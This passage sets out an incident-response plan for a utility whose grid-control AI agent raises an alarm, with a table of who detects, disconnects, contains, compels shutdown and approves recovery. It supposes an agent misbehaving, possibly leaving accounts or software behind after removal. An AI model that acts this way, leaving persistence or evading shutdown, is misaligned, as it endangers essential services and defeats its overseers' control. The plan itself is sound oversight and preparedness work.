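| Detect | Treat the alarm as real unless someone shows within 30 minutes that it is false | The developer's incident commander on duty |
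| Protect the grid | Disconnect the agent and return to conventional controls | The utility's shift supervisor |
| Escalate | Warn other customers and the government | The developer's chief security officer |
| Contain | Stop the model and cancel its credentials | The developer's incident commander |
| Compel | Order a shutdown if the developer can't or won't act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, if the bill becomes law |
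| Keep essential services going | Choose which customers lose supply if there is a shortage | The grid operator's shift manager, from a list agreed in advance |
| Recover | Decide whether the agent may return | The utility's chief executive, after an independent review |

The shift supervisor should be able to disconnect the agent without waiting for anyone else in the table, because the supervisor can reconnect it if the alarm was false. Stopping the model for every customer calls for stronger evidence and a more senior decision-maker.

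Recovery needs as much planning as the shutdown. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem as agents spread, so a utility may need its recovery plan more than once. Under Sobel's amendment, a data centre could not resume operations until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. At the utility, the independent review should establish what went wrong, check for accounts or software the agent left behind, and repeat the tests the agent passed before it was first connected. The agent could then return with read-only access and regain its other permissions one at a time.

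The people listed in the table also need to rehearse together. RAND runs exercises in which participants play senior American national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. A utility's exercise should include the developer and the grid operator. Every post needs a deputy who can act alone, because alerts can come outside working hours. The one that finally led OpenAI to investigate its agents came on a Sunday.
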